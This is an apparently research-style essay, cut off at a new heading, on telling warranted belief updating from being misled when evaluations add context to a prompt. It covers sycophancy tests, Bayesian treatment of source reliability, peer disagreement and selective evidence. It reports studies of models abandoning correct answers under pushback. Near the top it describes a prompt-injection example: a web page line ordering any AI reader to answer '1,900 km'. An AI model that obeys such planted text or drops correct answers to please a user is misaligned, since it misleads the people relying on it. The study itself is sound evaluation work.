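# Telling Warranted Belief Updating from Being Misled in Evaluations That Add Context

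## What a comparison with and without added context can show

Almost anything in a language model's prompt can alter its answer. To study this influence, researchers ask a model a question, ask it again with some extra text, and treat the difference between the two answers as the effect of that text. The method is inexpensive and needs no access to the model's internals. The difference is harder to interpret, because useful information, pressure and trickery can all change an answer, and some answers change even when the prompt stays the same.

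Take a question with a settled answer: how long is the Danube? Reference works give about 2,850 kilometres. A researcher could ask it in five ways:

1. On its own.
2. With a remark from the user: "I think it's about 1,900 km, but I'm really not sure."
3. With a paragraph arguing that the usual figure includes side channels and that the river proper runs for 1,900 km.
4. Under the heading "Item 1,900".
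5. With a web page about European rivers, one line of which orders any AI system reading it to answer "1,900 km".

The reply to the first version is the baseline answer. The added context is any text that a later version has and the first lacks, and a shift is any difference between the later reply and the baseline. Researchers who study sycophancy, roughly a model's excessive deference to the person it is talking to, use prompts like version 2. Version 3 is a persuasion experiment. Version 4 comes from the study of anchoring, the influence of a recently seen number on a later estimate. Version 5 comes from the study of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model was only supposed to read.

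A well-informed person would not treat these four additions alike. An item number is irrelevant to a question about a river. How much the argument should count depends on how good its reasoning is. The user's remark is weak evidence, though it would be stronger from a hydrologist. The web page may contain an accurate table of river lengths a few lines above the planted instruction. The size of a shift is therefore hard to interpret without first working out how large it should have been.

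Checking whether the added text was true also does little to separate warranted updating from being misled. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on questions they had answered correctly with no document in the prompt. The models switched to the wrong answer suggested by an added passage on 29% of those items when the passage was true but did not apply to the question, and on 75% when it was false but did apply.

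### One prompt or two turns

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and call the two layouts for this comparison "belief injection" and "rebuttal". In belief injection, the researcher includes the user's view in the same prompt as the question and compares the reply with one from a prompt without that view. In a rebuttal study, the model answers first, the user objects in a second turn, and the researcher checks whether the model keeps its answer.

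Adding context in a single prompt and adding it in a second turn are different experiments. The two answers in a single-prompt comparison come from separate runs, so the model never revises an answer. When the context comes in a second turn, the model responds to text that includes its own first answer and an objection to it.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured how much the way a rival answer is presented matters. They collected pairs of conflicting answers to the same multiple-choice questions, one from the model under test and one from another model. In one condition, a user gave the rival answer as a follow-up. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and had to pick the more accurate one. Models chose the rival answer more often when it came as a follow-up, although its content was the same. The original answer was right in only about half of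 the pairs, so choosing the rival answer more often doesn't necessarily mean making more errors. But how often a model chooses the rival answer in one condition can't be used to predict how often it will in the other.

Another problem with a bare "Are you sure?" is that it mixes whatever content a challenge has with the social signal that someone disagrees, as *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Who Flips?* instead challenges correct answers with only an argument for a wrong option, one to ten sentences long. The share of correct answers that models abandoned ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. This method does not fully separate content from disagreement, because the challenge began with "However" and stated that the reasoning supported another choice, which is still mild disagreement.

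### Credence and log-odds

Counting flips leaves out how firmly a model holds each answer. The usual measure is credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. For a model, credence is the probability it states or the one its output implies.

A credence of *p* in a claim, such as that the Danube is longer than 2,500 km, corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of these odds.

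| Credence | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.94 | 16 to 1 | 2.77 |
| 0.985 | 64 to 1 | 4.16 |

The log-odds rise by 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, from each row of the table to the next. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence, evidence that is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false warrants exactly this increase, wherever the model starts. Log-odds are convenient because the changes warranted by independent pieces of evidence can be added together. The same evidence raises the probability by 30 percentage points at the first step, 14 at the second and about 4 at the third.

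Suppose two models are shown a user's doubt about the claim. The first model's probability for the claim drops from 0.55 to 0.45, so its answer changes from yes to no. The second model's probability drops from 0.99 to 0.60, so it still answers yes. A count of changed answers includes only the first model, even though the second moved about ten times as far in log-odds (4.2 compared with 0.4).

### What "belief" means

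Some may object that a model can't have a credence because a program has no beliefs, and philosophers have not settled whether that is true. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes information that a model only stores from internal states that would count as belief. The question matters for measurement because, as *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) notes, if models lack credences, every statement that literally attributes one to them is mistaken.

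Evaluations need only a behavioural definition of belief, in which a model's belief is an observable commitment in its output, such as an answer, a choice or a stated probability. This definition requires no assumption about inner states. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses a related view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing that belief to it helps predict its behaviour.

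Whether it does help is something one can test, and Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did so. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. On every case they asked for 16 outputs, among them a probability, a yes-or-no decision and several bets. They then supposed that one hidden number per case, *z*, lay behind all 16. For a yes-or-no output the assumed relation was

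log-odds of choosing yes = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*, with *b* above zero,

so that a higher *z* always makes a yes more likely. Estimating *z* from some of a model's outputs, they predicted the rest. For highly capable models the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In the best models the stated probability alone supplied over 90% of the predictive performance that all the other outputs together could give. Weaker models did much worse.

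That is decent support for treating a strong model's stated probability as its credence. But the 16 prompts varied the kind of output requested and the stakes, without adding a user's opinion or a counterargument, so the result does not establish that stated probabilities still track decisions when someone tries to sway the model.

Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation within a case depended on which round of reasoning preceded the answer. A baseline credence therefore depends partly on the particular run, and one baseline answer is a small sample of what the model would say.

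### Several explanations for one flip

In the Danube example, suppose the model answers 2,850 km to the bare question and 1,900 km after the user's hesitant remark. This difference could have several causes. The model may have treated the remark as evidence, since people who volunteer a figure are right more often than a random guess would be. It may have given the remark more weight than it would give the same words from anyone other than the user. It may have guessed what the user wanted it to say, with no change in what it would tell a neutral examiner. It may have taken the remark as an instruction to use 1,900 km for the rest of the conversation. Or the difference may be due to chance, and a second run of the bare question would have produced 1,900 km too.

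All five produce the same pair of answers. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains that models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role, so an experimenter who alters the context cannot easily tell a changed belief from a performance. Even seemingly harmless text can reduce accuracy. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), this happened both when the added sentence was true and when it was the model's own earlier answer.

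In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) put 200 mathematics and reasoning questions to four models and followed each answer with one of several fixed replies. GPT-5.2 fell from 133 correct answers to 67 after "Are you sure?", but only to 114 after "You are wrong!" Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, going from 131 to 132 after the question and to 49 after the contradiction. Neither reply contains any information about the mathematics. If changed answers measured only deference to an objection, the blunter objection should have lowered both models' scores more, but it lowered GPT-5.2's score much less. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that GPT-5.2 treats an expression of doubt as a sign of error. That may be right, but the number of changed answers would look the same if the model had taken "Are you sure?" as a request for a different answer.

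A paired comparison can show that a model moved toward a user's cue, but not whether the move was sycophantic. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) call a response sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the model moves toward it, and the move sacrifices accuracy, independent reasoning or a correction that the user needed. The experimenter supplies the cue and the comparison detects the movement. The third condition needs a separate judgement, for which Li, Barry and colleagues propose asking whether a knowledgeable and honest adviser would have said something materially different. A model that moves toward a user because the user gave good evidence meets the first two conditions but is updating properly.

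Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, add that whether an update is warranted should depend on the support available when the model answers. That support does not include the correct answer, so an update can be warranted even if the new answer is false, or unwarranted even if it is true.

### What the first studies counted as failure

Earlier work mostly judged failure by the answer key. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants in both layouts. In the single-prompt version, the user gave a tentative opinion about the answer, and failure meant a loss of accuracy against the baseline. Suggesting a wrong answer cut accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in LLaMA 2. In the two-turn version, the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and failure meant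 apologising for a correct answer or abandoning it. In one exchange, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Sharma and colleagues grant that when a model should defer is "a nuanced question", and they do not try to answer it with their measures.

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, ran the two-turn design with ten models, seven classification tasks and five challenges, some of which cited a teacher or a doctorate. On average, models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17% between the first and final answers. The researchers measured failure by this drop.

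A model can lose accuracy even when it changes a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, because it may start with many more right answers. All ten models changed wrong answers at the higher rate, as one would want. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. But about 88 of every 100 GPT-4 answers were right to begin with, so it lost about nine right answers and gained at most four. Laban and colleagues noted a related flaw in measuring the drop in accuracy. A "stubborn" model that never changed an answer would show no drop, but nobody would want to use it.

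### What experts count as sycophancy

Three years later the field still had no common standard. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or a related subject, and 94.3% agreed that it is a significant problem in current systems. The respondents also rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The group's average ratings gave a very stable ranking, but individual experts agreed poorly with one another, with a single-rater reliability of 0.184, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

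Ye and colleagues note that Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which is built on factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tests how far models validate people who ask for personal advice. Both results can be correct, since the two tests measure different behaviours under the name "sycophancy".

Changing from a correct to an incorrect position after pushback ranked highest of the 24 items, with a mean of 2.13. Changing from an incorrect to a correct position after pushback averaged almost exactly neutral, and opinions on it varied more widely. The wording of the two items differs only in whether the model's first or final answer is the correct one. Neither item specifies what the pushback contained. This matters a great deal for the second item, because a model could drop an error after learning from the user's explanation, or it could drop it just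 because the user said "wrong" and be correct only by luck.

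## How far a claim should move a belief

A user who says only "wrong" may still give a model some information, because people tend to object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. How much information depends on how reliably they do so. Bayes' rule turns that reliability into the size of an update, most simply in terms of odds:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio

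The likelihood ratio for an answer is the probability that the speaker would make the claim if that answer is correct, divided by the probability that they would make it if the answer is wrong. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) uses Bayes' rule as a standard for everyday argument and counts a speaker's word as evidence like any other. Belief in a claim should rise if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is true, fall if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is false, as with a known liar, and stay the same if both are equally likely, which gives a ratio of 1.

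If a model has a credence of 0.75 in B on a question with two possible answers, A and B, its odds for B are 3 to 1. Suppose a source that gets 70% of such questions right, whichever answer is correct, says A. It would say A 30% of the time if B were correct and 70% of the time if A were. The likelihood ratio for B is therefore 3/7, which lowers the odds from 3 to 9/7 and the credence to 0.5625. The model should be considerably less sure of B but should still answer B.

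| How often the source is right | Likelihood ratio for B | Credence in B after the source says A | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 | B |
| 60% | 2/3 | 0.667 | B |
| 70% | 3/7 | 0.5625 | B |
| 75% | 1/3 | 0.50 | tie |
| 90% | 1/9 | 0.25 | A |

The model here starts with 75% credence in B, so it should switch to A only if the source supporting A is more than 75% accurate. Switching for a less accurate source is an overreaction, and staying with B despite a more accurate one is an underreaction.

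If the 70% source had said B instead, the same arithmetic would have raised the credence to 0.875. Before the source speaks, the model should expect it to say B with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4. The weighted average of the two possible results is 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5625 = 0.75, which is the credence the model started with. A model that loses confidence when a source disagrees should therefore gain some when the same source agrees, and if it only ever loses confidence, something other than evidence is changing its belief.

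Many benchmarks offer four options, which changes what an accuracy figure means. A source that is right half the time is useless on a two-option question. On a four-option question, if its mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options, it says A half the time when A is correct and one time in six when B is. Its claim is therefore evidence for A, since it is three times as likely to say A when A is correct as when B is. If the model starts with 0.75 on B and an even split over the rest, its credence in B should drop to about 0.64 when the source says A. A should overtake B only if the source's accuracy is above 75%, the same threshold as with two options.

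### When the source's reliability is unknown

How accurate a user is is rarely known. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares two ways of handling this uncertainty, both of which revise belief in the claim and trust in the source together.

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann assume that a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser whose reports have nothing to do with the truth. The listener doesn't know which. Call the listener's probability that the source is reliable *r*, and suppose a randomiser says A half the time. The source is then right with probability

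*r* + (1 − *r*)/2.

If *r* is 0.4, this comes to 0.7, and a claim of A lowers the credence in B from 0.75 to 0.5625 as before. The claim also changes *r*. With *p* for the listener's earlier credence in A, the new value is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *r*)/2),

which is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Trust falls because A looked improbable and a randomiser is more likely than a reliable source to assert something improbable. On the next, unrelated question the listener should treat this source as right 62.5% of the time instead of 70%. People seem to reason in roughly this way. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that an unexpected claim lowers trust in whoever makes it, even while trust in the speaker governs how much the claim counts.

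Doubt about a source also limits how far its evidence can move a belief. Hahn and colleagues calculate the effect of increasingly strong messages from a source with a 60% chance of being reliable. Belief levels off well short of certainty, even when the message has a likelihood ratio of nearly ten trillion. If the source, when unreliable, behaves like Bovens and Hartmann's randomiser, a listener whose belief starts at 0.5 can never get past 0.8, however strong the message.

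The strength of a message and the reliability of its source combine by multiplication, so a good source should add more to good evidence than to poor evidence, at least while the listener is still far from certain. Hahn and colleagues asked 97 sixth-form students how convinced someone should be that a drug was safe. The speaker cited either one experiment or fifty that had found no side effects, and had read about them either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. Ratings were higher for fifty experiments than for one, and higher for *Science* than for the email. When fifty experiments were reported in *Science*, the rating was higher than the two effects added together would predict.

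Erik Olsson's model, the other one that Merdes and colleagues examine, lets reliability take any value from always wrong to always right. The choice of model matters when a user says A, then B, then A again. Under Bovens and Hartmann's assumptions, no reliable source could contradict itself, so trust drops to zero and belief returns to where it began. Olsson's model allows for a source that is right most of the time. But researchers usually apply it to one report at a time, which makes the final belief depend on the order of the reports. Merdes and colleagues find it hard to see that as rational. A useful check for a long conversation is therefore whether the model being tested reaches the same credence, as it should, when the same people give the same reports in a different order.

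Neither approach avoids circularity. If listeners judge sources by whether they agree with what the listeners already believe, and those beliefs are badly mistaken, they will come to distrust the people who are right. It is safer to compare a source's past reports with known outcomes, but a model can seldom do that in a single conversation unless the prompt includes the source's track record.

### Copies, echoes and "Are you sure?"

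If three people who each get 70% of such questions right say A, and they worked independently, their likelihood ratios multiply and the credence in B falls from 0.75 to 0.19. If two of them copied the first, it should fall only to 0.5625. Copying is often partial. Suppose a second person copies the first person half the time and otherwise judges independently. The second report of A then favours A by a factor of about 1.3, compared with 2.3 for an independent report, and the credence in B ends just below one half. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their beliefs when sources are independent or share a background, and found support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of changing trust.

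A user who repeats a claim in every message is the simplest case of copying. Someone who has settled on an answer will repeat it whether or not it is correct, so the repetition adds almost no evidence for it.

A speaker can also repeat what the listener already knows, and the speaker's general accuracy can then overstate how much the claim should move the listener. Suppose a user took answer A from a web page that the model has already read and taken into account. The user may be right 70% of the time in general, but anyone relying on that page would say A whether or not it was true. Given everything the model already has, the user's claim therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the model's belief.

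A bare "Are you sure?" is evidence against an answer only to the extent that people ask it more often about wrong answers than right ones. If a user asks it after 30% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, the odds on B halve from 3 to 1.5, and the model's credence in B falls from 0.75 to 0.60. On a two-option question, the model would have reason to switch only if the user asked more than three times as often about wrong answers as about right ones, or more than nineteen times as often if the model had started at 0.95. With four options and the remaining credence split evenly among the other three, a model that started at 0.75 would need a factor above nine before any rival overtook B, because the question doesn't indicate which rival is right.

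In experiments like those of Sharma and colleagues or Saadat and Nemzer, the challenge follows every answer, right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1, but the model has no access to that fact. In ordinary conversation the ratio is probably somewhat higher, so it would be sensible for the model to become slightly less confident when challenged, but not to abandon confident answers wholesale.

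### Disagreement between equals

Another person's opinion can count even when the listener can look at the evidence directly. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, gives the uncontroversial reason that the other person may have evidence the listener lacks. A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann seems to go further, showing that people who update by Bayes' rule from the same starting probabilities cannot go on disagreeing if they have common knowledge of each other's opinions. But people who share starting probabilities already agree about what any piece of evidence would show, so the theorem doesn't apply to two people who judge the same evidence differently.

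Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they know the evidence equally well and are equally good at assessing it. A peer who disagrees brings no new facts, but the disagreement may still be a sign that the listener has made a mistake.

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that disagreement from an equally reliable person is a reason to become less confident. In his example, five friends split a restaurant bill, and two of them work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Over many such dinners, each has been right equally often when they disagreed. Christensen holds that each should now give the two figures roughly equal credence. He compares them to two watches of the same make, equally dependable so far, that read 4:10 and 4:20. Wearing one of the watches is no reason to trust it more. His general principle is that a person deciding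 who probably made the mistake must set aside the reasoning in dispute. The friend who got $43 can't conclude that the other is wrong because the answer is $43, since that assumes what is at issue.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, turns this into a rule about probabilities. When someone learns of a disagreement, their confidence that they are right should equal the probability they would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right if such a disagreement arose. That probability should account for whatever they have since learned about the circumstances. Suppose they expected to be right in 80% of the disagreements that arise in hot weather, because heat muddles their friend. If the two then disagree on a hot day, they should be 80% confident that they are right. Between peers in ordinary conditions the figure is 50%, which is why Elga's position is called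 the equal weight view.

If a model is right on 75% of two-choice questions, a source is right on 70%, and their errors are independent, then the model is right in 56.25% of their disagreements. If the source is also right on 75%, the model is right in 50% of them.

Elga's main argument is about two equally good judges of horse races who compare verdicts over a long series of races and never learn the results. If one judge could reasonably be 70% confident of being right in each disagreement, that judge would eventually have strong grounds for claiming the better record, merely from having disagreed. Elga calls this absurd, and it is hard to see how someone who defends giving extra weight to one's own judgment could accept it.

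The rule does not require splitting the difference with everybody. If the friend at the restaurant announces a share of $450, more than the whole bill, Christensen thinks the other diner can keep their own answer. Checking that a share doesn't exceed the total is far less prone to error than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently hasn't done it. But being very confident isn't enough to justify keeping a belief. In another of Christensen's cases, a friend holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery and must add three numbers on it to get the entry. One person does the sum and concludes that the ticket lost, but the friend does it and announces a win. The first person should become far less sure that it lost, even though the odds against winning were a million to one at the start. This follows from Bayes' rule, because a mistake in addition would very rarely produce the winning number.

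Kelly takes the opposite side in a 2006 paper, arguing that what a person should believe after a disagreement depends on who in fact assessed the evidence correctly. Just as one of two equally strong chess players can win a game, one of two equally good reasoners can do better on a particular occasion. The one who did better may keep their original belief, while the other should give theirs up.

Kelly (2010) later softened this position in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. He still rejects equal weight but defends a "total evidence view", on which both the original evidence and the peers' opinions matter. Suppose two peers have credences of 0.8 and 0.2, and their shared evidence really supports 0.2. Equal weight requires both to move to 0.5, as though the evidence stopped mattering once they had formed opinions about it. On Kelly's later view, the person at 0.2 should move up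 somewhat, but less than the other moves down.

The dispute remains open. *More hope for conciliationism* acknowledges that, since those early papers, philosophers have largely rejected the view that one should move toward the opinions of peers who disagree. In *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, Weatherson (2013) objects that many able philosophers reject the equal weight view, so by its own standard, anyone who believes it must become less confident in it.

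The views differ on how a model should respond when a user disputes its answer. Under Elga's rule, the model's new credence in its answer should equal how often it turns out to be right when someone like this user disagrees with it on a question like this one. Under Kelly's earlier position, all that matters is whether the evidence supported the original answer. His later position lets the model concede a lot if its answer rested on a hazy recollection, but only a little if it rested on a sound proof.

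Elga's version is more practical for evaluation because a researcher can estimate the frequency from records. Kelly's earlier view is hard to use as advice because a flawed derivation can look as convincing as a sound one to whoever produced it, so both would seem to justify keeping the original answer. But Elga's rule is incomplete too. He acknowledges that he has no general answer to how far one should trust a given adviser, and in most benchmark prompts the model knows almost nothing about the user. All of these positions allow a model to check its work again. If it finds an arithmetic error, it has a new reason to change its answer, and the user's standing no longer matters much.

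### Why the outcome does not settle the matter

Suppose that a model has a credence of 0.75 in B on each of 1,000 questions, that B is correct on 750 of them, and that the 90% source answers every question. The source says A on 300 questions, and A is correct on 225 of those. A model that follows Bayes' rule switches to A all 300 times. Scoring by outcomes would count 225 of these switches as corrections and 75 as caving. But the model had the same information in all 300 cases, so switching must have been equally reasonable in each.

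Shapira and colleagues object to scoring by outcome because it would hold a model responsible for information it could not have used. The same reasoning applies to a model that looks stubborn because it keeps its original answer. If a source that is right 60% of the time says A, a model that had given B a probability of 0.75 should stay with B, even though it will be wrong in a third of those disagreements.

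A useful model has to give true answers, and a warranted answer that turns out false is little comfort to users. Over many cases, though, warranted updating also produces more true answers. On the 300 disputed questions, the model that switches gets 225 right, while one that never switches gets 75. If a model keeps losing accuracy by deferring to a source described as 90% accurate, either that figure or the model's estimate of its own accuracy is wrong. But accuracy can be used to check updating this way only if the questions are a fair sample. If a researcher keeps only questions that the model first answered correctly, and then has the source back a wrong option every time, the source is wrong in 100% of cases, whatever accuracy the prompt states.

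### What remains when nobody knows the likelihoods

One objection is that the percentages in these examples are invented. No one knows how often an anonymous user is right about the length of the Danube, so a standard that depends on such a number may seem useless for real conversations.

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) sets out four conditions for belief updating that can be checked without exact likelihoods. Evidence for a claim should raise confidence in it, evidence against it should lower confidence, irrelevant material should leave confidence unchanged, and stronger evidence should produce higher confidence than weaker evidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed the third condition when irrelevant passages lowered its average stated confidence on science questions from 0.85 to 0.71.

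It is usually clear which way a claim should move a belief, even when the claim comes from a stranger. Merdes and colleagues argue that what people say must, on average, be true more often than not, or communication would not be worth the trouble. So an ordinary user's claim should pull a model slightly toward it, unless there is some sign of deceit or of a slanted choice of facts. It is often clear how to rank sources too, since a source with a better record should count for more. The frontier models that Shapira and colleagues tested meet this standard, at least in that they adopt a source's answer more often as its stated accuracy rises. The tenth repetition of the same remark should have no effect, just as an item number should have none.

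The calculation can also be run backwards, from the size of a model's shift to the source accuracy that would justify it. Suppose a model goes from 0.95 for B to 0.05 after a user says, "I think it's A, but I'm really not sure." On a two-option question, this changes the odds by a factor of 361, which would be right only if the source were correct 99.7% of the time. A researcher can see that this is too much without knowing the user's real accuracy. Even if the researcher has only the model's final answers, a switch away from a credence of 0.95 is justified only if the source is right more than 95% of the time.

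The standard doesn't settle finer differences. After a stranger's claim, a drop from 0.75 to either 0.70 or 0.60 may be defensible. Philosophers disagree about whether a body of evidence ever supports exactly one credence. Kelly doubts it, and thinks that two people with slightly different credences may both be fully reasonable and know that they both are. A researcher who wants to grade the size of an update more closely has to supply information that conversation leaves out, as Shapira and colleagues did in some prompts by stating what percentage of earlier questions the source had answered correctly. Even then, the model has to judge whether that record carries over to the current question.

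## How a reasonable update can still mislead

A warranted update can still end in a false answer, so the word "misled" is ambiguous. People use it both for a listener who reasoned badly and for one who reasoned well from what a dishonest speaker told them. Here it means only that the added context moved the model toward a falsehood, whether or not the update was warranted or the person who supplied the context acted fairly.

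The length of the Danube, about 2,850 km, provides an example of each combination of update and result:

| | The new answer is true | The new answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Warranted update** | The model moves from 1,900 km to 2,850 km after reading a hydrological survey. | The model half remembers 2,850 km but moves to 2,580 km, because a normally reliable atlas has two digits swapped. |
| **Unwarranted update** | The model moves from 1,900 km to 2,850 km because the question has the heading "Item 2,850". | The model moves from 2,850 km to 1,900 km after a user repeats a hesitant guess five times. |

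An evaluator can't tell how the sender behaved from whether the new answer is true or how well the model updated. The misprint in the atlas was an accident, but if someone had altered the page to deceive readers, the model would have seen the same digits and had the same reason to trust them.

### True facts from an interested party

A sender can mislead a listener by choosing which true facts to share. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much an interested party can gain by controlling the evidence, even when the listener reasons perfectly.

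In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both start with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. But the law requires the prosecutor to report the outcome in full, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

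With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. An investigation that always revealed the truth would produce 30 convictions per 100 defendants. The prosecutor does best with one that always incriminates guilty defendants and incriminates innocent ones 3/7 of the time. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which raises the odds of guilt from 3/7 to exactly 1. The judge therefore convicts 60 people, half of them innocent.

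The judge has made no mistake. Her credence in guilt is 0.5 after an incriminating result and 0 after the other result, so its average is still 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision depends on a threshold. Lowering her credence from 0.3 to 0 does not hurt the prosecutor, since the judge would have acquitted anyway, while raising it to 0.5 leads to a conviction. The judge gains nothing, because she decides 70 cases out of 100 correctly with or without the investigation.

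Even so, she knows how often the investigation incriminates innocent people, an advantage that a model reading a user's message usually lacks. If she wrongly believed the rate was only one in ten, an incriminating result would raise her credence in guilt to 0.81. Her arithmetic would be correct, but it would use the wrong rate for the investigation the prosecutor ran.

### Allowing for what the sender left out

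Unlike the prosecutor, sellers and advocates can often hide results. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can withhold data about a product but can't falsify them. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer assumes the worst about it, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. This is because if buyers took silence to mean average quality, sellers with better products would disclose their quality, and silence would come to mean below-average quality. The best of the remaining sellers would then disclose theirs too, and so on, until only those with the worst products had reason to stay silent.

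Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable items and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This buyer's position is closer to that of a model reading a short argument from someone with an interest in the answer.

The right discount for selected evidence can be large. Suppose a company has run ten independent trials of a drug. Each has a 0.7 chance of a favourable result if the drug works and a 0.3 chance if it doesn't. The company shows a listener three favourable trials. If it had picked those three at random, the likelihood ratio would be (7/3)³, or about 12.7, enough to raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.93. But if the company shows three favourable trials whenever it has that many, the ratio is only about 1.6, because even a useless drug would produce at least three favourable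 results 62% of the time. The credence should then rise only to 0.62, and if the company had run thirty trials, the credence should hardly change.

The listener sees the same three reports in all of these cases. How much the listener should update depends on how many trials there were and how the company chose which to report, and the reports may not reveal either. Milgrom suggested modelling a seller whose stock of data the buyer cannot verify, but did not pursue the idea.

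A favourable fact can even be a reason to lower confidence in a claim. If the company had room to show three favourable trials but showed only one, it probably had only one, and a credence of 0.5 should drop to about 0.001. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) predicts that weak evidence will lower confidence in this way only when listeners expect the speaker to be trying to persuade them with the strongest evidence available. In an experiment using a game called the Stick Contest, a model of listeners who reason like this fitted people's judgements better than the alternatives did. The rule in *From Evidence to Belief* that evidence for a claim should raise confidence in it therefore needs a qualification. A model that becomes less confident after reading a weak argument for a claim may have reasonably inferred that the advocate had nothing better to offer.

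### What the speaker stands to gain

Knowing what a speaker wants helps in working out how they chose their evidence. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against accidental and deliberate misinformation. This vigilance covers both a speaker's competence and their motives. A figure such as "right 70% of the time" measures competence, but a highly competent speaker may still have a reason to give bad advice.

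Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, express motives as a formula. The value to the speaker of getting the listener to take a particular action is

λ × the listener's gain + (1 − λ) × the speaker's gain,

where λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. Speakers tend to say whatever steers the listener toward actions they value highly. The listener then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the advice, asking how likely this speaker would have been to give it if the action were good for the listener, and how likely if it weren't. In simulations, the listener trusted altruistic speakers whatever they stood to gain, and trusted self-interested ones less as their gain grew.

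Suppose a neighbour would always recommend an excellent credit card, and would recommend a mediocre one 10% of the time. A recommendation then has a likelihood ratio of 10. If a referral bonus raises that 10% to 80%, the ratio falls to 1.25, because the bonus is enough to explain the advice even if the card is mediocre.

Oktar and colleagues asked 77 people to rate a credit card recommended by a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner. The adviser would receive a bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. People trusted advisers less as the bonus grew and more when they saw them as more altruistic. When a stranger recommended the card, some ratings fell below the neutral midpoint, so people seem to have taken the recommendation as a sign that the card might be bad for them.

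That pattern alone doesn't show that people's reasoning matches the model. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) repeated the test with 626 people and added scenarios about houses and prescriptions. A crude rule that subtracted the speaker's incentive from the speaker's perceived benevolence fitted the answers at least as well as the Bayesian model. In a second experiment, with 555 people, the adviser and the listener shared the benefit, for instance by splitting the referral bonus. Larger incentives then increased trust, which the Bayesian model predicted and the crude rule did not. The researchers excluded 83 people who didn't understand that the benefit was shared, so the result shows how people use an incentive they understand, not whether they usually notice one.

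Suspicion can also slow learning. In simulations by Fang, Hawkins and colleagues (*A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, 2025), listeners who assumed that the speaker wanted to inform them learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easily swayed by selected truths. Listeners who considered what else the speaker could have said took longer but came closer to the truth, even when the speaker only wanted to persuade. Researchers, including Wu, Liu and colleagues (*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, 2025), have begun to test language models for this kind of vigilance. In one such test, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) found frontier models highly susceptible to malicious advisers.

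### Evidence chosen to agree with the listener

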